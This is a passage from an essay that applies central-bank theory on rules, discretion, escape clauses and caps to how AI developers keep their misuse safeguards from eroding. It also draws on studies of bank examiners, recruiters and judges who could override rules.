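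A constant charge also works poorly when the temptation varies. Suppose the temptation is 6 when a rival has just launched a product and 2 otherwise, equally often, and users can see which it is. A constant charge of 4 is always off by 2, for a loss of 1. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1996), in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found that a strict appointee is useful alongside a contract in such cases. For example, if the appointee feels only half of each temptation and faces a charge of 2, the charge is off by 1 and the loss falls to 0.25.

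A penalty is also harder to base on x than on inflation. Inflation is a published number, and New Zealand's contract with its central bank governor relied on that. But x is the harmful use that gets through, which a developer discovers only by looking for it. Staff who lose pay for each miss they find may search less thoroughly.

A simpler method is to set a target that is deliberately too strict. If the target is 2 below s, the level the evidence justifies, and staff usually exceed it by 2, they end up at s. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, judged that inflation targets look much easier to implement than Walsh's contracts and may be useful even if banks overshoot them on average. In his model, a target still leaves inflation too variable unless the bank is also somewhat stricter than society. A developer that used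 this method would miss its own published target most of the time, which outsiders could easily mistake for bad faith.

### Paying to override

Another approach keeps the rule but lets the developer break it by accepting a penalty. Rogoff credits Robert Flood and Peter Isard (1989) and Susanne Lohmann (1992) with escape clauses that apply when a shock exceeds a certain size. In Lohmann's version, the policymaker appoints a strict central banker but can dismiss the banker by accepting a penalty, so the banker gives way when a shock is extreme.

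Suppose the rule is x = 0 and overriding it adds 9 to the developer's loss. If the developer keeps the rule, its loss is s² + 4e. If it overrides the rule, it moves to its preferred point, s + 2, and its loss before adding the 9 is 4 − 4(s + 2 − e). The move reduces its loss by (s + 2)², so overriding is worthwhile when (s + 2)² is more than 9, which means s is above 1 or below −5.

Under the same clause, the developer therefore loosens on fairly modest evidence that the safeguard is too strict, but tightens only on overwhelming evidence that it is too lax. This happens because the developer compares the rule with its own preferred level, s + 2, instead of s. When the evidence justifies loosening by 1, the developer wants to loosen by 3, so the rule seems badly wrong. When the evidence calls for tightening by 3, it wants to tighten by only 1, and the gain from doing so is too small to justify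 losing 9 by using the clause.

If s is again spread evenly between −3 and 3, the developer overrides the rule to loosen a third of the time and never overrides it to tighten. Users come to expect a looseness of 1.33. Before counting the penalty for overriding, the average loss is 2.89, hardly better than the 3 it would have been without the clause. If the penalty is real damage, such as lost trust, and not a fine that somebody else can use, it adds another 3. The total loss is then 5.89, which is worse than the loss of 4 under full discretion.

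A promise with a penalty for breaking it that is too small to prevent a breach can thus be worse than either a firm rule or no rule. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observed that abandoning a stronger commitment carries a larger penalty, and gave this as a key reason why policymakers hold back from making strong commitments.

Setting two prices is a simple way to correct the asymmetry. Since the developer always overshoots by 2, an override improves on the rule only when s is more than 2 away from zero. Charging 16 for loosening and nothing for tightening produces exactly those overrides. The average loss falls to 2.22, again before counting the price. In a company, this might mean that any member of the safety staff can tighten a filter immediately, while loosening it requires a senior person's signature and a published reason.

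The power to override can also influence decisions when nobody uses it. Suppose a strict safety officer would choose x = s, while the chief executive wants s + 2 and would gain 4 by overriding the officer. If overriding also carries a penalty of 9, the officer can ignore the threat. If the penalty is only 1, the officer has to concede s + 1 to keep control of the decision, and an outsider would see a loosened safeguard but no override.

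If the penalty for using an escape clause is high, policymakers may not use it in time. Rogoff believes central banks were too slow to activate an escape clause in the 2008 financial crisis, and that this helped make the recession deeper and longer.

### A cap with freedom beneath it

In this model, a developer is tempted to make its safeguards too loose but never too strict, so a rule only needs to limit how loose they can be.

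Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that has private information about the economy and a temptation to create surprise inflation. They concluded that society does best with a legal cap on inflation and free choice below it. The stronger the temptation relative to the private information, the less freedom the bank should have, and in a severe case it should have none. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) reached a related result for people who are tempted to overspend but will also discover genuine needs. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and leaves people free to choose above it.

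For safeguards, the developer chooses s + 2 or the cap, whichever is lower. The best cap depends on how widely s varies.

| Spread of s | Fixed rule | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 1.33 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| −3 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |
| −6 to 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.11 |

In the top row, the developer's knowledge is worth too little to justify any freedom, so the cap is zero and always binds. In the middle row, the developer is free a third of the time, when the evidence calls for strictness. The cap in that row gives the same 2.22 as the escape clause with two prices, without any payment.

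A cap also defends directly against erosion. In the earlier example, each loosening step raised the number of missed harmful sessions by 10%, starting from 50 a day. A cap of 100 would allow the first seven steps and block the eighth, however small it looked. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first generation works the same way, provided that somebody runs the comparison. A cap on false positives would not prevent erosion, because it would push the developer to loosen its safeguards, which it already wants to do.

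### Changing the rule in advance

Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, allow a central bank to change its own target, but only one period ahead. The central bank has private information about lasting shocks, so the information is still useful when the new target applies.

The delay matters because users will already expect an announced loosening by the time it arrives, so the developer can no longer gain by surprising them. Its best choice is then its honest forecast of s. If s typically moves by 0.5 between the announcement and the change, the average loss is 0.25. If it typically moves by 2, the loss is 4, and the developer might as well have kept its discretion.

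Advance notice therefore works well for loosening based on slow-moving evidence, such as a study of how much a blocked subject helps attackers. It would be a bad idea for tightening, since a developer that finds a new danger should act the same day. It also would not restrain a firm that profits from leniency its customers already expect, or one that leaves other people to bear the harm, because such a firm would announce an excessive loosening well in advance and carry it out on schedule.

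### Models built for AI

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm developing a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm is more eager to proceed than society is, and it learns things the regulator doesn't. The regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn or how fast, so it seeks the policy with the best worst-case outcome. That policy lets the firm proceed without any extra tax up to a hard limit, which should move with the regulator's beliefs, not the firm's.

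The firm can safely be left free to stop early because it is more eager than the regulator to continue. If it learns something that makes it stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which each month without bad news makes the firm slightly more confident, but not enough to justify continuing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a loosened safeguard has a 50% chance of being dangerous and that, if it is, the harm has a 10% chance of coming to light each month. After six quiet months, the probability of danger has fallen to about 35%. A firm that wanted only better than even odds of safety would carry on after the first quiet month, while a society that wanted the probability of danger below 10% would have to wait 21 months. The absence of a scandal is evidence of safety, but that evidence builds slowly when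 most misuse goes unnoticed.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the firm and the regulator can also learn by waiting, because some side effects appear only with time. The best policy is then a cap on how fast the technology may scale up, and the cap again changes with the evidence. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both has the best worst-case outcome and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A developer might take this as an argument for loosening safeguards in small steps, with a pause after each so that misuse has time to show up.

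That last result doesn't solve time inconsistency for a developer that sets its own limits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator wants what society wants and gains nothing from surprising anyone, so it doesn't face the kind of temptation in Barro and Gordon's model, as a company supervising itself does. The technology in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model is also irreversible, whereas a developer can reverse a change to a cut-off, though not the spread of what people learned in the meantime.

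Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated how much a fixed rule can raise risk even when nobody is tempted to depart from it. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator must fix how an AI company divides its computing power among stronger models, safety research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research doesn't also speed up AI capabilities, the regulator's split leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than it would be under the best fixed split chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the gap can reach 8.4 points, because the regulator has misjudged the rule's drawbacks as well as its benefits.

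A fixed rule may therefore do almost as well as a flexible one when new information would barely change the decision, even if the uncertainty is enormous. But the fixed rule may leave people unsafe. In one of the ten cases, where danger continues after the most capable model is finished, the fixed splits chosen under the tightest of Gan's three limits on lost customer services still leave the probability of catastrophe above 98%. All these probabilities come from an assumed scenario in which catastrophe is 75% likely at full speed, so the comparisons are more informative than the levels.

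Gan also compares constant splits with splits that change at milestones fixed in advance. When the computing power for extra safety research is taken from customers, the best constant split leaves a 57.7% chance of catastrophe. Allowing one planned change lowers this to 52.1%, and allowing eleven lowers it only to 51.0%. Most of the benefit of changing the split therefore comes from a single well-placed change, which requires no discretion because it is planned in advance.

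A regulator can also promise more than it can deliver. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator that promises both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay of 12 months for any new capability. In the main scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reducing the risk to the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months of pure safety research, out of at most 30 available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the regulator has to break one of its promises.

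Safeguards can put a developer in the same position. Suppose it promises to miss at most 50 harmful sessions a day and to block at most 75,000 harmless ones. In the worked example with cut-offs A and B, only the better classifier met both conditions. If the developer can't build one, it will have to choose which promise to break, probably under pressure from the customers who notice the false positives. It would be wiser to make that choice beforehand.

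### The size of the temptation

The temptation of 4 used in these calculations is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true value, and it can't be derived from the models. A fixed rule beats discretion only while the standard deviation of s is below 1 if the temptation is 2, or below 4 if the temptation is 8.

A developer's behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the temptation either. Outsiders who saw an average looseness of 3 couldn't tell whether the temptation was 6 or the evidence justified most of the loosening. The developer could give some users a more lenient cut-off and check whether more of them stay, but this wouldn't separate the value of leniency in general from the value of a surprise. Only the value of a surprise creates the trap in Barro and Gordon's model.

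Gan quotes Anthropic's statement, in its registration filing, that demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply. A company that can't serve all its customers should have less to gain from pleasing one more, at least in the short run. Yet it may care a great deal about which customers it keeps and what they tell others.

The next table therefore shows how each remedy performs if someone designs it for a temptation of 4 but the true temptation is different. It gives the average loss when s is spread evenly between −3 and 3.

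| Actual temptation | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 1 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| Charge of 4 per unit | 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Decision-maker who feels a quarter of the temptation | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 2.22 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed rule at 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The charge works perfectly if the estimate is right, but leads to a very large loss if the temptation is three times as large as estimated. The cap always leaves some loss, but never more than 4, however strong the temptation becomes. The strict decision-maker does best in most columns, but only because this version of the model leaves out the weak response to emergencies that Rogoff found and assumes that a company can find someone who feels exactly a quarter of the pressure and keep that person in the job.

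## What the record of central banks shows

Central banks have tried several of these remedies, and economists have decades of data on what followed. Much of the argument has been about whether a central bank should follow a written formula.

### A fixed growth rate for money

Milton Friedman proposed about the simplest formula possible for the money supply. It would grow at a fixed rate, matched to the economy's long-run growth, through booms and recessions. He came to this view during the 1950s, as he increasingly blamed the Federal Reserve for helping to start the Great Depression and then deepening it.

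The formula depends on velocity, which is how often people spend each unit of money in a year. Growth in money plus growth in velocity roughly equals inflation plus growth in output. Suppose money grows by 4.5% and output by 2.5%. If velocity is steady, inflation is 2%. If velocity rises by 3%, inflation is 5%, and if it falls by 3%, prices fall by 1%. The central bank has followed its rule in all three cases. *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (Taylor, 1993) noted that the experience of the 1980s showed that velocity isn't stable in the short run. By then most researchers preferred rules that respond to the state of the economy.

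The United States also tried a softer version, in which Congress made the Fed set its own targets for money growth. Carl Walsh described what went wrong in a discussion printed with Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan's *Policy Rule Legislation in Practice* (2016). The Fed set several targets for several measures of money, and critics complained that at least one measure always hit its target. The Fed also practised "base drift", starting each new target from wherever money had ended up. Suppose the target is 5% growth from a base of 100, and money reaches 108 instead of 105. The original path leads to about 110 in the second year, but a new 5% target starting from 108 allows 113. The Fed could hit that target without making up for the miss. Safeguards erode in the same way when reviewers compare each loosening only with the previous setting.

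### Taylor's formula

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate between banks that the Fed steers:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above its trend. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above trend, the formula gives an interest rate of 4 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 7.5%. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, it gives 4%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation.

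The coefficients are round numbers that Taylor chose to represent recent research, including a comparison of nine economic models from different institutions. The exact numbers varied across the models, but responding to prices and output generally worked better than responding to the money supply or the exchange rate. The formula also matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, apart from a clear gap in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock market crashed.

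Taylor didn't want anyone to follow the formula mechanically. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the average monthly price of oil rose from $17 in July to $36 in October. The formula called for higher interest rates, because prices would rise by more than output fell. But traders in the futures market seemed to expect the shock to pass, since the price for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4 a barrel while the price for immediate delivery rose by $25. Taylor therefore thought raising rates would have been a mistake.

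That is a good example of a justified departure because the evidence was new, public, and bore directly on why the formula was wrong in this case. A developer that loosens a safeguard can seldom cite evidence as clear as a futures price.

### Did staying near the formula help?

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Deviations from rules-based policy and their effects*, measured the gap between the actual interest rate and the one Taylor's formula prescribed, using only data that policymakers had at the time. They then used a statistical test to split the years from 1965 to 2013 into periods of small and large gaps, so that hindsight about the economy couldn't influence the dates. They called the small-gap periods rules-based and the large-gap periods discretionary.

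Policy was rules-based until 1974, discretionary until 1985, rules-based again until 2000 and discretionary from 2001. The economy did better in the rules-based periods on all six measures, which combined inflation and unemployment in different ways. The result also held for two variants of the formula.

Four periods in one country are a small sample, though, and bad times can themselves cause departures from a formula. A central bank facing a financial crisis will probably do unusual things, and the economy will look bad whatever the bank does. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (Teryoshin, 2023) studied nine countries. Economies were more stable when policy was closer to the formula, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing of the changes suggested that policy and stability affected each other.

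The choice of formula matters too. Many economists favour rules under which the interest rate moves only gradually from its previous level. Papell said in the 2016 discussion that he and his colleagues had tried three such rules and found no relation between departures from them and economic performance. John Taylor explained this by saying that such a rule carries past mistakes forward. If last quarter's rate was wrong, the rule still starts from it, and policy looks compliant as long as it moves slowly. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan later found, in *Policy Rules and Economic Performance* (2021), that performance was better when policy stayed close to the rule for the vast majority of the rules they tested, so the original result doesn't depend on a single formula.

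Small gaps can also hide a drift. In *The Taylor Principles* (2014), the same three economists considered the direction of each gap as well as its size, and found a single era from 1965 to 1979 in which interest rates were too low. Their other paper had classed most of those years as rules-based, presumably because the early gaps were small, though mostly in the same direction. Anyone checking a safeguard for erosion should therefore see whether the small departures cancel out.

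No central bank in these studies had bound itself to Taylor's formula, which is a larger problem for the present question. Teryoshin points out that several countries kept close to it in the late 1960s and early 1970s, decades before Taylor published it. The studies therefore give some support to Bennett McCallum's recommendation to behave predictably, but they can't show whether a binding promise would have produced that behaviour. Banks also sometimes departed from the formula openly. Taylor (2011), in *The Rules-Discretion Cycle in Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, traces the American swing towards discretion to the 1960s, when the president's 1962 economic report argued for more intervention.

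### Independent central banks and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen developed countries to see whether it helps to put monetary policy out of politicians' reach. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank, but political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to lower inflation without visible harm to the other measures, much as the theory of inflation bias would predict.

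The comparison depends on how economists score independence. They mostly use the law that governs each bank to answer questions such as whether its head serves for more than five years and whether the government must approve its decisions. One index that Alesina and Summers used has eight such questions about political independence, and the Fed scores five. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) warns that the law may not match practice.

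A more basic objection in the same report is that a country whose public strongly dislikes inflation may both create an independent central bank and vote out governments that let prices rise. Inflation would then be low even without the independent bank. The studies don't measure public opinion, so they can't rule this out. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, adds to the doubt. It covered 72 countries and found that legal independence went with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, which suggests that a statute alone isn't enough to keep inflation low.

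According to the Congressional Research Service, the results of central bank independence seem to come mainly from the bank's power to refuse to finance the government's deficit, while shielding its board from politics had a negligible effect. If something similar holds inside companies, a safety team's right to refuse a particular request may matter more than who appoints its members, though a finding about government deficits is weak evidence about safety teams.

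### What happens when a president leans on the Fed

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 to examine how pressure affects particular decisions, which comparisons of laws can't show. The schedules list more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six in eight years for Bill Clinton.

A president may meet with the Fed's chairman just to get advice about a recession, so a meeting isn't necessarily pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode with a fairly clear motive. Nixon wanted a strong economy for the 1972 election and pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to cut interest rates. At Burns's swearing-in, Nixon had joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that the president's views were right. In secret White House recordings, Nixon asks an adviser whether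 his influence on Burns had gone as far as it could. Burns never outright admits in his diary that he gave in. But 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee before the election were for tighter policy than Burns obtained, while 12 of the 17 after it were for easier policy.

Drechsel put the contacts into a statistical model with interest rates, prices, output and government finances. The model defines a burst of pressure as more contacts, lower interest rates and higher prices, and it assumes that pressure explains most of the jump in contacts in late 1971. Prices rise in the first two quarters by definition, but the size of the rise and how long it lasts come from the data.

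Ten extra contacts in a quarter lead to interest rates about one percentage point lower and, after several years, prices about 4% higher. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in six months, an average of 17 a quarter. At that rate, one quarter's contacts would raise prices by about 7%, assuming that all 17 were pressure, though the margin of error is wide. US prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so such pressure was one cause of inflation among many.

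Drechsel found no clear gain in output or employment from political pressure on the Federal Reserve, which fits Barro and Gordon's model. The estimates for output are imprecise, though, so a modest gain is possible. Pressure also raised people's expectations of inflation by much more than an ordinary rate cut did, probably because the public could see the pressure.

Nixon's pressure is also a test of the research on Taylor's formula. In the 2016 paper, policy in the early 1970s looks close to the formula, except for one short departure in 1971. A watchdog that checked only for large departures would have had little to report in the years when Nixon was pressing hardest.

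Contacts are a less useful measure of pressure today, because a president can press the Fed hard by complaining about interest rates in public. The schedules of Donald Trump and Joe Biden aren't public yet, but the calendars of Fed chairs show nine contacts in Trump's first term and three under Biden. Drechsel doesn't treat private meetings as the only channel of pressure, and other researchers have measured pressure from Trump's posts on Twitter.

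The Fed can also be slow to follow a formula for reasons that may have little to do with presidents. Under rules like Taylor's, the Fed would have raised interest rates in 2021 as inflation rose, but it didn't start until spring 2022.

### New Zealand's target and the American bills

In 1990 New Zealand became the first country to adopt an explicit inflation target, as part of reforms that made stable prices the central bank's main task and gave the bank more independence. A written agreement with the governor set out the target. This left the bank free to choose interest rates while making it easy to see when it missed the target.

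Inflation in New Zealand averaged 12.5% in the 1980s and 2.0% in the 1990s, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service collected. The agreements may well have contributed to this drop of 10.5 points, but the figures can't separate their effect from whatever was lowering inflation nearly everywhere. Average inflation across the 18 industrial countries in the same table fell from 8.1% to 3.2%, with the largest drops where inflation had been highest. Portugal's fell by 12.2 points, more than New Zealand's.

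In the United States, two bills took a weaker approach, requiring the Fed to publish a rule and explain any departure from it. The House of Representatives' Federal Reserve Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014 would have let the Fed choose its own rule, but its chair would have had to explain any departure to Congress. The Fed would also have had to justify any substantial difference between its rule and Taylor's original formula. A 2015 Senate bill would have required a quarterly report on any rules the Fed had used, with the mathematics and an explanation of changes, but it named no reference formula. Both bills got through committee, but neither had come before the full chamber when Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Papell and Prodan examined them in 2016. A later proposal, the CHOICE Act, would have had an outside official, the Comptroller General, check compliance, according to Walsh's *The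 Challenges with Rules-Based Policy Implementation*.

Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, called the House bill a "grave mistake" that would undermine the bank's independence. Alan Blinder thought the Fed would hear it as a threat against departing from Taylor's formula. They worried that compulsory explanations would give politicians a new way to apply pressure. Taylor argued in 2017 that independence alone hadn't prevented swings away from rules, and suggested more reporting as a remedy.

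The bills also had a practical weakness. Neither defined a departure, so Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues counted any gap of more than two percentage points as one and asked when the Fed would have had to explain itself. The answer depended on which version of the formula the Fed had chosen. Several versions come from objections Fed officials raised to Taylor's criticism of the Fed.

| Version of the formula | When the gap exceeded two points, 1991–2015 |
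|---|---|
| Original, all consumer prices | 2001, 2003–2004, 2008–2009, 2011–2015 |
| Original, consumer prices without food and energy | 2001–2002, 2011–2015 |
| Original, a different price index without food and energy | most quarters of 2012–2015 |
| Twice the weight on output | 1992, 2000–2004, 2008–2010, late 2014, early 2015 |
| Original, with a normal interest rate that varies over time | 2003–2005, 2008–2009, late 2014 |

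Taylor had criticised the Fed for keeping rates too low in 2003–2005. That departure from his rule disappears if the inflation measure excludes food and energy. The change is defensible because food and energy prices are volatile, and officials had honest reasons for preferring it. But a central bank that may choose its own measure can often choose one that shows it followed the rule. Under every version of the rule, the Fed's actual rates were at times far from the prescribed ones, so the Fed would have had to either explain itself repeatedly or keep changing its rule.

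Michael Dotsey, another economist at the 2016 discussion, opposed the House bill but supported some kinds of monitoring. He distinguished checking whether a central bank meets its goal, such as an inflation target, from checking how it sets its instrument, the interest rate. A clear goal can protect a bank from pressure, because everybody can see when politicians are asking the bank to miss it. Checking the interest rate is riskier, because it helps only if the checkers know roughly what the rate should be. Dotsey thought economists didn't know this, and preferred detailed reports in which the Fed would compare its decisions with several simple rules.

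### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The lessons about evasion apply best to AI, because they depend little on economics. A developer that publishes results from ten safety tests can usually point to one that held steady, just as the Fed could point to a measure of money that was on target. Naming the main test in advance would prevent this.

The evidence that rules or independence improve results is much harder to transfer to AI. A central bank has a legal mandate and a target that anyone can check against figures published every few months. If it is too lenient, the effect on prices is visible within a few years. The worst harms from AI misuse may be so rare that a developer's record is almost no help in judging whether it is too lenient. If loosening a safeguard doubled the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 10% a year, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without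 one, compared with 77% under the stricter setting. A central bank can also raise interest rates after a mistake, and a country can live with prices 7% higher over a decade, but a developer can't undo a release that helped someone build a weapon.

Developers also have no agreed measure of the harm that gets through their safeguards. Fed officials and their critics disagreed about which price index to use, but they had indices to choose from. Outsiders could in principle inspect a developer's instrument, for example by asking for the classifier's cut-off and any changes to it, but this is the kind of monitoring that Dotsey trusted less. They would also have nothing like the nine models that economists had used to compare interest-rate rules.

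The pressure on an AI developer also differs from that on a central bank, partly because the developer has rivals. Drechsel could study pressure from one powerful person whose schedule was archived, whereas a developer hears from users, large customers and its own sales staff, and much of that leaves no public trace. Committee votes may be the easiest part of central bank practice to copy. Those from Burns's time show which way his colleagues disagreed with him, and a company could record the direction of internal disagreement whenever it loosens a safeguard.

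## Studies of staff who could override rules in other organisations

At a central bank, one committee sets one interest rate, but at an AI developer the people who loosen safeguards are often ordinary staff, such as an engineer who moves a cut-off or a reviewer who grants a customer an exemption. Judges, recruiters, bank examiners, content moderators and rocket engineers have worked in a similar position, with a rule, score or limit that they could depart from.

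Some staff who can override rules are too lenient from their first day and stay about equally lenient for years. Others start close to the rule and become more lenient over time. Only growing leniency can be a sign of erosion. An organisation can retrain or replace a reviewer who is always too lenient, but growing leniency may affect everyone at once, including the people whose job is to notice it.

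### Bank examiners who were lenient throughout

American bank supervision provides the clearest measurement of steady leniency. The state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), both supervise each bank with a state charter. They rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). A 1994 law meant to reduce bureaucracy led the two supervisors to take turns examining healthy banks, usually every 12 or 18 months.

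*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations to compare the examiners from 1996 to 2010. The turns follow a fixed schedule, so a bank shouldn't be systematically weaker during federal turns. If its ratings are worse then, the examiners are the likely reason.

| Rating changes | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
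| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest for the score on a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgment. State examiners also partly reversed the stricter federal ratings. On average, a bank's rating was 0.07 points worse after a federal examination, and this difference shrank to 0.02 points after the next state one. Ratings kept alternating this way while their average slowly worsened, so there is no sign that state examiners became more lenient with each turn.

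State examiners' leniency did vary with the local economy. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between the two sets of examiners was about 50% larger. Agarwal and colleagues think state examiners were trying to protect local jobs and lending. A downgrade does the most local damage when banks are already weak, so examiners are most tempted to be lenient when strictness matters most, much as with the soft budget constraint.

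Besides pressure, some of the leniency probably came from failing to spot problems, because the gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners and in states with more experienced staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting a job there. Examiners in the more lenient states were less likely to move on to jobs in finance.

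The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected to an earlier draft of the study, saying that state and federal examiners share information and coordinate their work, that examiners need judgment and local knowledge, and that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Coordination can't easily explain the results, because it should make the two sets of ratings more alike. The objection about accuracy is stronger. The best answer to it is that banks with a larger past gap between federal and state ratings were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40% higher likelihood. This is a correlation, and Agarwal and colleagues say that reading it as cause and effect would require further assumptions.

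The study also examined the start of the rotation, before which both supervisors watched a bank all the time. Compared with similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed, banks that moved to alternating examinations got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Taking turns with a more lenient supervisor therefore seems to have weakened the stricter one. A developer could have the same problem if two teams take turns approving exemptions, even if both work from the same written policy.

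### Recruiters who overruled a test

Recruiters who often overruled a hiring test also made worse decisions on average, though "leniency" may not describe their mistakes. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

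After firms introduced the test, 445 recruiters hired 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants. The study mainly measured how long the new workers stayed, which mattered because half of those who left did so within 99 days, after firms had paid for weeks of training. The test increased the average stay by about a quarter, so its ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and passed over the higher-rated one. Suppose six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have produced the maximum, 3 × 6 = 18. The exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study.

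Recruiters whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time. They should have hired better people if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that rate.

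The data didn't include job offers, which is a serious gap. A recruiter may have hired a yellow applicant only because every green had turned the job down. But the result held among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same recruiter passed over and hired later. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the 4% estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

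The study found no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers, which might have made up for their shorter stays, though it could check hourly output for only about a quarter of the hires. Nobody assigned discretion at random, so the study can't show what would have happened if firms had forbidden exceptions. Some recruiters may have had good reasons for the exceptions they made. Hoffman and colleagues point to later theoretical work by Alex Frankel in which a firm may do best to cap the number of exceptions, much like the caps on looseness in the economic models.

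The study gives no evidence of erosion. The benefit of the test appeared to grow in the quarters after its introduction, possibly because recruiters learned how to use it.

### Judges who returned to old habits

In Kentucky, by contrast, judges relied less on a new rule over time. A 2011 law required them to consult a risk score when deciding whether someone awaiting trial had to pay bail. The law made release without payment the default for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override this.

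Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law changed, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson found that the law caused only a small rise in the number of people who went home before trial, and that this rise also faded. It was presumably small because many of those released without bail would otherwise have paid it.

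Stevenson's data are good evidence that a rule can lose its effect while its text stays the same. But the judges became stricter over time, going back to requiring money bail. This may be because judges hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but seldom learn that someone kept in jail would have behaved well. AI developers hear mostly about the opposite mistake, being too strict. If people with discretion move away from whichever mistake draws more complaints, judges would become stricter and AI developers would loosen their safeguards. Stevenson's data don't test this idea.

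Missed court dates and crimes before trial increased along with releases, so some of the return to bail could have been a reasonable correction by judges who had learned from the results. Stevenson interprets it as a return to their previous habits. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if judges had recorded detailed reasons. Kentucky also adopted a different scoring tool in 2013, and the study covers a single state, so other local changes could have contributed.

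Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also considered Virginia, where judges receive a risk score when sentencing people for certain crimes. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that the scores influenced sentences, but judges seemed to use them less over time. That makes two states in which a score's influence faded. Virginia's judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. This leniency makes the judges look worse at predicting crime, but many of them probably thought young people were less to blame. Staff who override a rule may be pursuing a legitimate aim that its designers left out.

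Requiring people to look at a score doesn't ensure that they use it consistently. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely, and that the judges it surveyed disagreed about whether risk assessment belonged in sentencing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which drew on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they cited the scores selectively at bail hearings to justify harsh conditions. A developer that requires staff to consult a safety test before loosening a safeguard might find that they cite the test in their paperwork mainly when it supports what they already wanted to do.

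### A list of exempt accounts

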